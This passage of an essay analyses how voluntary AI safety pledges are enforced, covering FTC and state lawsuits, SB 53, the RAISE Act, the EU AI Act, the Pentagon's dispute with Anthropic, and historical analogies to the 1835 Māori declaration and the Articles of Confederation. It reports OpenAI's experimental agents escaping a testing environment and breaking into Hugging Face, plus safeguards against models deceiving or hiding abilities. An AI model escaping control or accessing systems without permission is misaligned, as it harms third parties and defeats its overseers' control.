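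The accord's first deadline will be a fairer test. If the reasoning above is right, nearly all six signatories will have announced an auditor by early January 2027, because naming one is easy and a missing name would be obvious. The depth of the audits will vary much more, at least while only the companies see the auditors' reports.

A promise to stop is the hardest to keep, because a company gains most from breaking it when rivals are close. Anthropic's revised policy, under which a pause depends partly on what competitors do, resembles the strategy in the model, where each company keeps its promise only while the others keep theirs. That strategy can support cooperation if everyone can see what the others are doing. If they can't, a company that wants to go ahead can justify it by saying that it suspects its rivals of doing the same.

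## How governments enforce, replace or override developers' promises

An existing law can attach a penalty to a promise that has none of its own. On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over attacks that its AI agents had carried out on other organisations' computers. He alleges, among other things, that the company assured the public it tested its models under strict control when it did not. Bonta sued under state laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances, not under any voluntary commitment.

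Governments can also write a promise into a statute, which then applies even to companies that never made the promise. And they can penalise a company for refusing to drop a promise, as Anthropic accuses the Pentagon of doing.

### When a promise misleads consumers

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency, enforces a ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". Under a policy it adopted in 1983, a statement is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning that it could affect their choices. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive. A company may be free not to promise a safety practice, but if it advertises one, the claim must be true.

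The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement, so the penalty often comes late. In 2011 it accused Facebook of telling users they could keep information private and then letting others see it. Facebook settled without paying a fine and accepted an order governing its future conduct. In 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for breaking that order. A developer that broke a safety promise would probably also face an order first and large penalties only if it offended again.

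*AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026) made the FTC's investigation of AI developers public on 30 September 2026, the day after the companies signed the White House accord. At the signing, Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with harmful uses of AI, and Duball noticed that he left out the FTC.

Two weeks later the agency sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena (Curi, 2026, in *Scoop*). According to a summary of Curi's report, Bot Mutiny's *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026), each demand runs to more than 50 pages and asks for records of security incidents and safeguards. It also asks for marketing materials, which matter because a deception case compares a company's public statements with what it did. The FTC also planned to make executives testify.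 The demands gather evidence and do not accuse either company of breaking the law.

Deception law works best against exact promises. If a company announces that it has hired an independent auditor and it has not, the statement is false. It would be much harder to prove that a company had broken the 2023 signatories' promise to "commit generally" to safety research. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a developer to promise less, or more vaguely. *Silent Revision* found that developers have been taking numbers out of their safety frameworks, but no one has shown that fear of lawsuits is the reason.

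States have similar laws. The Florida Attorney General sued OpenAI in June 2026 under Florida's deceptive practices act. According to Barmann (2026), in *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, the central claim is that OpenAI released ChatGPT without knowing whether it was safe. On 28 September, Florida asked for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from developing models without independent oversight. The next day, OpenAI promised to hire an outside auditor. If Florida wins, a court could hold the company to something like that promise.

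### When a promise misleads investors

Investors can bring their own claim if they bought shares because of a false statement. Under Rule 10b-5, the main American rule against securities fraud, they must show that the company made a false or misleading statement about something important, that it did so knowingly or with extreme recklessness, that they relied on the statement, and that they lost money as a result. If the registration document for a public share offering contains an important false statement, buyers in that offering can usually sue the company without proving that it meant to deceive them.

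Two cases from other industries suggest that courts are more willing to hold companies to factual claims than to statements of aspiration. Hewlett-Packard's chief executive resigned in 2010 after breaching the company's ethics code, and shareholders sued because the company had publicly promoted that code. In 2017 the federal appeals court that covers California rejected their claim, reasoning that a code of ethics describes what a company aspires to and does not guarantee that everyone will follow it. Massey Energy, a coal company, had told investors that its injury rate was low. After an explosion killed 29 of its miners in 2010, investors alleged that the figures were false. A judge let the case proceed, and it settled for $265 million.

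A developer's statement that it puts safety first is closer to Hewlett-Packard's code, while a statement that it ran a particular test before releasing a model is closer to Massey's injury rate.

Anthropic became more exposed to such claims when it sold shares to the public in November 2026 (Associated Press, *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*, November 2026). According to Duball, the company had warned in its prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" and said that errors or misalignment in autonomous systems could cause real-world harm. Specific warnings like these help protect a company, because investors who have read about a danger cannot easily claim that the company hid it. Giving them also requires the company to describe its risks to investors more frankly than it might in a joint pledge.

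### California's duty to follow a published framework

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, lets the state enforce a developer's promises without finding a misled customer or investor. The law firm Jenner & Block's *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* calls it the first American law regulating frontier developers. Since 1 January 2026 it has required large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The act defines these as developers with yearly revenue above $500 million that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

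A company can still change its framework, but it must publish any important change, with its reasons, within 30 days. It must not mislead the public about whether it is complying. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. The law concerns catastrophic risks. Nolan (2026) describes these in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* as incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage.

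The first public dispute over the act came within six weeks. In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that it rated "high" risk for cybersecurity. OpenAI's framework called for safeguards at that level to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before the release.

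OpenAI replied that the safeguards were necessary only for a model that combined high cybersecurity risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report released with the model. Its tests and internal experts had found no long-range autonomy, but OpenAI said it had no definitive way to measure this ability and was relying on substitute measures. The Midas Project argued that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led the rankings for completing tasks autonomously.

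The attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law but would not say whether it was investigating. The dispute so far did not settle how strictly a court would read a framework. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it, but SB 53 does not require them to treat a safety framework that way. If a developer can clarify its own rule on the day it applies the rule, the duty to follow the framework constrains the developer much less.

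Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, called the possible breach embarrassing because the act requires so little. A company can adopt a safety plan of its choice and change it when necessary, as long as it follows the plan and tells the truth about it.

### The suits over the Hugging Face attack

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's experimental agents got out of a testing environment and broke into Hugging Face over about two and a half days. OpenAI says it found out only when Hugging Face told it, days later. At least two suits over the attack are at an early stage in San Francisco Superior Court.

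Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a non-profit, sued OpenAI on 29 September, the day of the White House accord. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) sets out LASST's argument that OpenAI broke California's computer crime law by knowingly accessing Hugging Face's systems without permission. LASST brings the claim under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which lets people sue over business conduct that broke another law and harmed them. To show harm, LASST says its staff had to divert dozens of hours from other work to brief regulators and the public about the attack, which may be a weak basis for a suit.

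OpenAI might answer that its agents acted on their own, so LASST also cites section 1714.46 of the Civil Code. Since January 2026, that section has barred a company from defending itself by saying that its AI "autonomously caused the harm". Duball attributes this rule to the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, but it comes from a separate law, AB 316. As Bot Mutiny describes it, the suit does not depend on whether OpenAI followed its published safety framework. LASST could not have sued for SB 53's penalties. It is asking for an order forbidding unauthorised access, not damages. OpenAI has called the suit "completely without merit".

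Bonta's suit has more to do with OpenAI's promises. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI repeatedly told the public it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments, but that it removed safeguards during testing, missed signs that agents had already escaped and broke its own internal policies. Bonta adds that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

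The complaint's title page cites the Unfair Competition Law and a public nuisance statute, but not SB 53. This choice makes sense because the attack on Hugging Face caused far less harm than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and the Unfair Competition Law covers misleading statements about any kind of risk. Its civil penalties are at most $2,500 per violation, but a court can count a great many violations. The court can also order a company to change how it works, which may matter more to OpenAI than the money.

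Bonta had already used another power that the signatories of a pledge lack. At the end of September he subpoenaed OpenAI, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). But a subpoena does not guarantee full answers. Johnson's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree* (2026) quotes the state's allegation that OpenAI sent only "a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages.

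All of this is one side's account. OpenAI's spokesperson said the suit seemed to single out the company for a problem every major AI lab had identified. That is a fair point about other developers' incidents, but it does not answer the charge that OpenAI misdescribed its own precautions.

### How pledges became statutes

Laws in California, New York and the European Union (EU) now require much of what developers first promised voluntarily.

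| Law | What it requires | Maximum penalty | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Publish a safety framework, follow it and report serious incidents | $1 million per violation | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Much the same, with reports of incidents due within 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | In force from 1 January 2027 |
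| EU, AI Act | Assess and reduce severe risks from the most powerful general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since 2 August 2025; fines possible since 2 August 2026 |

California's legislature explicitly linked SB 53 to the earlier pledges. It wrote in the bill's findings that major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry practice, but that not all of them reported enough to protect the public. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in September 2024. Lawmakers could argue for SB 53 more easily because they were asking companies to do what most of the large ones said they were already doing.

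New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing with lawmakers to cut the fines and bring the text closer to California's law. The act gives companies less time to report an incident than the 15 days California usually allows, and creates an office in the state's financial regulator to oversee developers.

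In the EU, the AI Act sets out broad duties, and a code of practice published in July 2025 supplies the detail. Companies that follow the code's safety chapter adopt a framework with risk levels, tests and safeguards, much like the one in the Seoul commitments. Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, compared the code's third draft with documents from more than a dozen companies. For most of the safety measures, they found relevant passages from at least five companies. This suggests that the drafters were mostly turning existing practices into a common standard. However, five is a minority of the companies examined, and a relevant passage does not prove that a company was fully carrying out the measure.

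Signing the code is voluntary, but the AI Act applies to companies whether or not they sign. Signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the act, while other companies must find another way to show it. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the safety chapter. Mistral signed the code although it never published the framework it had promised at Seoul. A law can therefore bind both companies that break their pledges and companies that never made any, as long as they do business where it applies.

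A fine deters a breach only when its size multiplied by the probability of paying it is greater than the company's gain from the breach. Suppose a developer with a yearly turnover of $10 billion could gain $50 million by skipping a safety test. A single fine of $1 million would not deter the developer even if it were certain to pay. The EU's maximum fine would be $300 million, which would deter it if the chance of paying were more than one in six. This comparison exaggerates the difference, because California could find several violations in one episode and a suit also brings bad publicity. But on fines alone, the EU law is the only one of the three likely to deter the largest companies.

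Disclosure laws may also be open to challenge in court. xAI has sued to block AB 2013, a separate California law that makes developers summarise their training data. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the company argues that this information is a trade secret, so forcing its disclosure amounts to taking private property without compensation. A victory for xAI could encourage challenges to other disclosure laws, though it would not strike down SB 53, which lets companies withhold trade secrets from what they publish.

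### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic set its own limits on military use, which were not part of any joint pledge. In July 2025 the company won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million. It then sought assurances that the government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the government refused to accept any restrictions (The Next Web, October 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*).

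Amodei explained the company's position in February 2026. He said current AI models were not reliable enough to choose and attack targets without a person involved. He also argued that AI could combine scattered data, much of which the government could legally buy, into a detailed picture of anyone's life, and that the law had not caught up. Anthropic was willing to support other military uses.

Pentagon officials said they had no plans to use Claude in either way, but wanted to be free to use it for any lawful purpose. In their view, Congress and the military decide what American forces may do, and a supplier should not be able to veto a lawful operation. This argument is serious because a company's executives answer to its owners, and few people would want a private firm to choose which of an elected government's orders the armed forces can carry out.

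The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk when it could have ended the contract and bought from another company. The label can shut a company out of defence work, and the government had mainly associated it with foreign adversaries. Officials had also threatened to use emergency powers to make Anthropic supply the model without its limits. Amodei pointed out that these threats contradicted each other, since officials were treating Claude as both a danger to national security and essential to it.

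Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts because the government had issued it under two laws. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that the designation under one law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

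The California court dealt with the government's motive, while the appeals court accepted that the risk was real. Both courts could be right, since officials can have a genuine security concern and also want to punish a critic. But the appeals court's reasoning could extend well beyond Anthropic, because any developer that can update a model, or refuse to, has some influence over how it behaves. If that influence counts as a security risk, the government could apply the same label to another supplier that insists on limits.

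In the game described earlier, a fine for breaking a promise reduces the temptation to break it. The designation increases that temptation by reducing the reward for keeping the promise. It also helps rivals with fewer restrictions. Within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic in February, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply its models for classified work, although it said it had secured similar limits.

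The dispute does not show that governments will override every safety promise. The accord's audits placed no burden on the Pentagon, and the White House asked for them. Anthropic's promise failed when a powerful customer wanted the product without conditions, much as Britain respected Māori independence only while that was little burden to it.

### Whether pledges delay law or prepare it

Supporters of self-regulation think companies can set standards sooner and with more technical knowledge than legislators can. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) says the September accord is in many ways a positive step towards a standard for governing frontier AI, though it leaves some questions open. House Speaker Mike Johnson also pointed to speed, telling reporters that advances in technology had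 "rendered obsolete" the principles in an earlier House report on AI, and that consensus on legislation was elusive. Trump said it was very hard for outsiders to get into the models because they are so complex.

These arguments support flexible rules better than no rules. SB 53 leaves each company to write its own framework, so the law does not become outdated whenever a new test appears. The models' complexity is also a reason to let an inspector see inside them, since the public cannot judge them from outside.

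Alex Pascal, who runs the Berkman Klein Center, a research centre at Harvard, takes the opposite view. He told NPR that only "robust legal liability", regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the harm, because companies make unsafe decisions and the public bears the consequences. A pledge does not remove the incentive to make such decisions, since a company that saves money by testing less does not pay for most of the damage a dangerous model could do. Pascal probably goes too far in saying that nothing else can reduce the risks, since several companies published safety frameworks after promising to do so at Seoul, but his argument is stronger for expensive precautions.

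Experiments suggest that voluntary programmes can weaken demand for law. In a study published in 2019, the political scientists Neil Malhotra and Michael Tomz and the psychologist Benoît Monin described voluntary environmental programmes to voters, activists and government officials. Even fairly modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek strict regulation, and the effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part. The study measured stated preferences about environmental rules, so its results may not carry over to AI or to votes in a legislature.

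California, New York and the EU all adopted laws after the companies made their first joint promises in 2023, and those laws borrowed from what the companies were already doing. But the US federal government has so far taken a voluntary approach instead of passing a statute. The law firm Faegre Drinker writes that developers have "the opportunity (but not the obligation)" to take part in the June 2026 review. Duball describes the September accord as a stopgap while Congress is at an impasse and Trump opposes federal legislation.

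It is harder to say that the accord caused the impasse. Congress had failed to agree on AI law before September 2026, and it has also failed for many years to pass a general privacy law, with no comparable pledge to explain the failure. In mid-November a comprehensive AI bill was still before Congress, according to Barmann, and OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it. If the companies had signed the accord only to avoid regulation, they would have had little reason to back the bill. They may have had other reasons to back it, though, since a single federal law can be easier to comply with than many state laws, and Congress has already tried to block states from regulating AI.

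On this evidence, pledges seem to make a law easier to write without making it much more likely to pass. Legislators in California and officials in Brussels who already wanted to regulate could point to companies' own frameworks as proof that the rules were workable. The drawback was that California's law adopted the weakest feature of the Seoul commitments, which is that each company decides how much risk is too much.

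## Where the comparison holds and where it fails

Nobody appears to have published the argument that the fate of the 1835 declaration is a warning about AI developers' pledges. The nearest published comparison is in *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI’s grab for Indigenous knowledge* (Hill, 2026), which reports on a workshop by the Māori technologist Amber Craig. Craig likens today's AI and data systems to the Doctrine of Discovery, the European legal idea that a Christian power could claim lands its explorers found. In her comparison, companies that take Māori knowledge without consent resemble the colonisers, not the chiefs. Taiuru, in *AI and data governance*, lists the declaration among the legal instruments that bear on the New Zealand government's AI strategy, which makes it a source of Māori rights rather than a model for company promises.

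So the argument has no author, and someone has to build it before anyone can test it. In full, it would go like this:

1. In 1835 the northern chiefs jointly signed a public text that nobody could make them keep.
2. The declaration failed.
3. It failed because nobody could enforce it.
4. AI developers have jointly signed public texts that nobody can make them keep.
5. Therefore the AI pledges will probably fail too.

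A person making the comparison in passing would probably leave out line 3, but the conclusion depends on it.

### What an argument from analogy needs

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), the philosopher Paul Bartha explains why counting likenesses is not a sound way to judge an analogy. He borrows an example from Peter Achinstein, who noticed that "has the same colour as" among swans follows the same logical rules as "is congruent with" among line segments. Swans of one colour gather in groups, but that is no reason to expect congruent lines to do so. Busby compared the declaration to Magna Carta and Trump compared the September accord to a constitution, a striking likeness that also has no bearing on whether anyone keeps a promise.

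Bartha's account sets two conditions. The first, prior association, is a clear connection in the known case between the shared features and the outcome. The second, potential for generalization, is reason to think the same connection could hold in the new case, which requires that the cases not differ in anything the connection depends on.

Bartha's example comes from geometry. Of all rectangles with a given perimeter, the square has the largest area, so one might guess that of all boxes with a given surface area, the cube has the largest volume. To judge the guess, he would take the proof for rectangles and check whether anything it uses is missing in three dimensions. In a historical case, an account of causes has to take the place of the proof.

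Another philosopher, John Norton, thinks nobody will ever find a general template for good analogies. *Norton's material theory of analogy* (Bartha, 2020) summarises his view that the strength of each inference comes from some fact specific to the cases being compared. Their disagreement matters little here, because both accounts require finding out why the declaration failed.

### Whether the declaration failed for want of an enforcer

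The declaration may not have failed. Historians dispute whether the confederation was real, and the usual lesson, that unenforced declarations achieve nothing, relies on the dismissive side. Te Ara's *1835 Declaration of Independence*, a page in New Zealand's official encyclopedia, says the chiefs were not consulted on the wording, which makes the text look like Busby's alone. But O'Malley quotes the Waitangi Tribunal's view that they were "not mere passive recipients", and he thinks the declaration deepened an alliance with the Crown that northern Māori had entered deliberately. If he is right, the chiefs got some of what they wanted.

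The objection defeats the usual lesson, because even on the dismissive reading, the declaration was one of the acts that led Britain to seek the chiefs' consent in 1840. But a narrower claim still holds. Nobody has found a law that the confederation made, and some of the signers fought each other in 1837. A historian who believes that the chiefs kept meeting can accept both facts. Britain also took control of New Zealand in 1840, whatever the chiefs had meant in 1835.

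The lack of an enforcer explains one of these two failures much better than the other. It helps explain why the chiefs made no known laws together, as their own example of the twelfth chief suggests, though Busby's delay and the killings at his house also hindered them.

The chiefs' loss of independence, the best-known part of the story, is the least useful part for understanding promises without an enforcer. An enforcer with power over every hapū would still have had no power over the Colonial Office or the ship that the land company sent out in 1839. A united north could perhaps have bargained harder, but the company would still have wanted land.

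### Points the two cases share

The table sets the cases side by side. Whether a row matters depends on whether it played a part in either failure.

| | The chiefs in 1835 | AI developers since 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Convenor | Busby, who wanted a government he could guide | Mostly governments with their own aims for AI |
| Power over members | None | None between companies, but each board controls its own |
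| Outsiders | De Thierry, later the land company and the British Crown | Developers that did not sign |
| Who could reinterpret the text | Mainly British officials | Mainly the signatories |
| What the signers did | Claimed authority and asked for protection | Promised to limit or check their own work |
| Who could legislate for them | Nobody outside; Britain claimed no sovereignty | The governments of the places where they do business |
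| Claim to self-government | That of peoples | None |

The congress failed partly because Busby had his own aims and discouraged the chiefs from making laws before he was ready. A convenor with other priorities could neglect an AI pledge in the same way. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarises the terms of the White House gathering as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." A president who wants companies to press ahead may not chase one that is slow to hire an auditor. So far, though, the White House has followed up more than Busby did, since its task force met the companies in December and agreed dates with them.

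The chiefs and the companies also both left rivals outside their agreements, but the resemblance is loose. Britain was very strong, while de Thierry was weak, and NZHistory describes his claims as "in the end easily dismissed". Most AI developers that have signed nothing are behind the leading signatories, so they are closer to de Thierry in strength. But they can still undermine a pledge by taking the signatories' customers, whereas no outsider affected the chiefs' promises to each other in that way.

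In both cases, a stronger party could also reinterpret the text. In 1836 that party was the British government, which promised protection on conditions that it would judge for itself. With AI pledges, it is usually the company that made the promise. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a paper on the strains in AI governance, notes that developers revise their commitments on their own, and rates voluntary commitments as failing on four of its six dimensions. Governments can also override a company's promise, as the Pentagon did with Anthropic's limits on military use, but companies have rewritten their own policies much more often.

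A text that nobody enforces is also hard for an opponent to abolish, and this similarity counts against the gloomy conclusion. Wang and colleagues note that the companies' 2023 commitments remained in place when Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI. The declaration likewise outlasted the British policy of 1840, and Māori movements were still citing it decades later.

### Differences that change the conclusion

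The chiefs claimed authority for themselves, while the companies promised to restrain themselves for other people's benefit, so failure harms different people in each case. The signers of 1835 and their hapū bore most of the loss when Britain took control, so they had good reason to want the declaration to work. If an AI developer skips a safety test, much of the harm may fall on people who signed nothing. The comparison is therefore too favourable to the pledges on this point.

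Other differences make the pledges look stronger. The confederation could not compel the chiefs, and a chief could not compel the hapū, but a company's directors can order managers to hire an auditor and dismiss them if they refuse. The accord's board committees could therefore matter, even though no signatory can give orders to another. However, a board answers to the company's owners and may have no reason to order compliance.

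Governments can also turn the promise into law, as California, New York and the European Union have done, and pressure for American federal legislation is growing. LaCasse reports that on 4 December 2026 Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates published an open letter asking Congress to act immediately and create a separate AI regulator. A failed pledge can therefore be a step towards an enforceable rule. The chiefs had no such authority above them, since Britain claimed no sovereignty in New Zealand in 1835. When Britain did take over lawmaking, it took from the chiefs the power they had declared.

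The comparison is also morally misleading if it considers only enforcement. The hapū were political communities with their own land, law and ancestors, and peoples have a claim to govern themselves that a business does not. The United Nations affirmed that claim for indigenous peoples in 2007. Britain took something that belonged to the chiefs and their people when it overrode rangatiratanga, whereas an elected legislature that regulates a company, even badly, does not colonise anyone. A company that compared itself to the chiefs would be claiming a grievance it does not have. A critic who treated the loss of Māori independence as merely the result of a missing penalty clause would be excusing the people who caused it.

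After these corrections, the 1835 case supports only the modest claim that parties may not keep a joint promise for long when keeping it requires sacrifice and they cannot safely punish each other. Even this claim rests on one case, and most of the written evidence comes from one man. Researchers who compare AI with nuclear weapons face a similar difficulty. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of that literature, cites a warning by Zaidi and Dafoe about drawing lessons from a single case and from a possibly biased historical record. The review also finds that a historical comparison can be useful without supplying a policy to copy, for instance by showing that people once took an ambitious proposal seriously. The declaration can be useful in this limited way, by suggesting a question to study in cases with better evidence.

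### What the American states paid without an enforcer

A better case is the Articles of Confederation, the agreement under which thirteen American states ran their common affairs from 1781 to 1789. Each state kept its "sovereignty, freedom, and independence" and joined the others in a "firm league of friendship" (Bill of Rights Institute, *The Articles of Confederation, 1781*). Congress could not tax, so it sent each state a requisition, a demand for a fixed share of the money Congress needed, and relied on the state to raise it.

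This case isolates the effect of having no enforcer much better than the declaration does. Congress set the quotas in dollars, and its Treasury counted what came in. The delegates who made the demands came from the states, so no outsider played Busby's part, and no foreign power took over the country in these years. Payment was also mandatory. When Congress asked for $3,777,062 in August 1786, it stated in a resolution, preserved by the online archive Documenting the American South, that the requisition was "obligatory on the States".

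During the war, the states paid roughly half of what Congress asked in 1781 and 1782, according to the magazine Financial History (2017). For the following years, the best source is a circular that the Board of Treasury sent to the states in 1786. It lists requisitions totaling $11,977,062 since September 1782, of which $8,523,252 was still unpaid. On those figures, the states had paid only 29%.

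That percentage is unfair to the states. The Board counted payments up to 30 June 1786, but its total for the sums demanded appears to include the requisition that Congress issued on 2 August. Subtracting that requisition leaves exactly $8,200,000, which strongly suggests that the Board had added it to a round sum. The states had paid about $3,454,000 of the older demands, or 42%. About a fifth of this was in indents (certificates for interest on the public debt), and the rest was in coin.

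| Requisitions | Amount asked | Share paid |
|---|---|---|
| 1781 and 1782 | Yearly war quotas | Roughly 50% |
| September 1782 to June 1786 | $8,200,000 | 42% |
| August 1786 | $3,777,062 | Between 0.02% and 2% |

The range in the last row comes from two conflicting accounts. Calvin Johnson's *The Rise of the Righteous Anger* (2005) reports that Congress collected only $663 from the 1786 requisition, while Financial History (2015) gives a figure of 2%, or about $75,500. The two figures may cover different dates or different kinds of payment, but either one shows that the system had almost stopped working. After meeting the running costs of government for two and a half years, the Board had $39,032 in coin left for its other debts. It warned that without a better way of raising money, the confederacy "must inevitably be dissolved".

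Dougherty and Cain (1997), in *Marginal cost sharing and the Articles of Confederation*, use the economics of public goods, which benefit everyone whether or not they paid, to explain why rational states would not share costs as the Articles intended. In a simple version of the reasoning, each dollar paid to Congress produces $3 worth of benefits, spread evenly over the thirteen states. If every state pays a dollar, each gets $3 back. But a state deciding on its own gets back only about 23 cents for each dollar it pays, and it shares in the benefits of the other states' payments regardless, so it does better by not paying.

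More generally, if a dollar produces b dollars of benefit in total and a state receives a share s of it, the state gains from paying only when

s × b > 1.

With b = 3, a state that receives half the benefit gets $1.50 for its dollar and will pay willingly. A state with the enemy at its border and the common army in between might be in this position. *An Empirical Test of Federalist and Anti-Federalist Theories of State Contributions, 1775-1783* (2009) examined requisitions for troops and found, with one important caveat, that states contributed when the army was protecting them, which is consistent with this kind of self-interest.

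The formula also fits AI pledges. A company gets a large share of the benefit of securing its model weights, but most of the benefit of checking a model for social harms goes to other people.

The states' record is also a warning about relying on disclosure. Everyone could see who had not paid. New Jersey openly refused the 1786 requisition, arguing that it already paid enough through the duties that New York and Philadelphia charged on its imports. The other states could do little except hold back their own money, which made matters worse. Quick detection of a breach deters a signatory only if someone then acts on it, and the same applies to an auditor's report on an AI developer.

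Some of the shortfall had other causes. Coin was scarce, and taxes on property and on each person had become heavy during the war. The states had also taken over much of the national debt by 1786. Pennsylvania, for example, gave its citizens state bonds in exchange for their national ones, so it was paying part of the common debt without sending all the money to Congress. The percentages therefore understate what the states paid, though the formula would predict that they would pay their own citizens first. Lack of money does not excuse AI developers, since all six signatories of the September accord can afford an auditor.

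Congress saw the problem early and in February 1781 asked for the power to collect import duties itself, which required the consent of every state. The states had defeated the request by December 1782, according to CSAC's *Grant of Temporary Power to Collect Import Duties* (2024), and Congress tried again in April 1783. By February 1786 a committee was reporting that the second plan had little support, according to an editors' note in the Massachusetts Historical Society's *Papers of John Adams, volume 18*.

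The Constitution that took effect in 1789 solved the problem by letting Congress tax importers directly instead of relying on the states for money. Customs duties brought in about $4.4 million by the end of 1791, more than the states had paid in nearly four years of requisitions. Trade and government also changed in this period, so the new power may not account for all of the increase.

A law on AI safety would work similarly, binding each developer without waiting for the others to agree. It would also be easier to obtain than the import duty was, because any one state could veto the duty under the Articles, whereas AI developers can lobby against a bill but cannot veto it.
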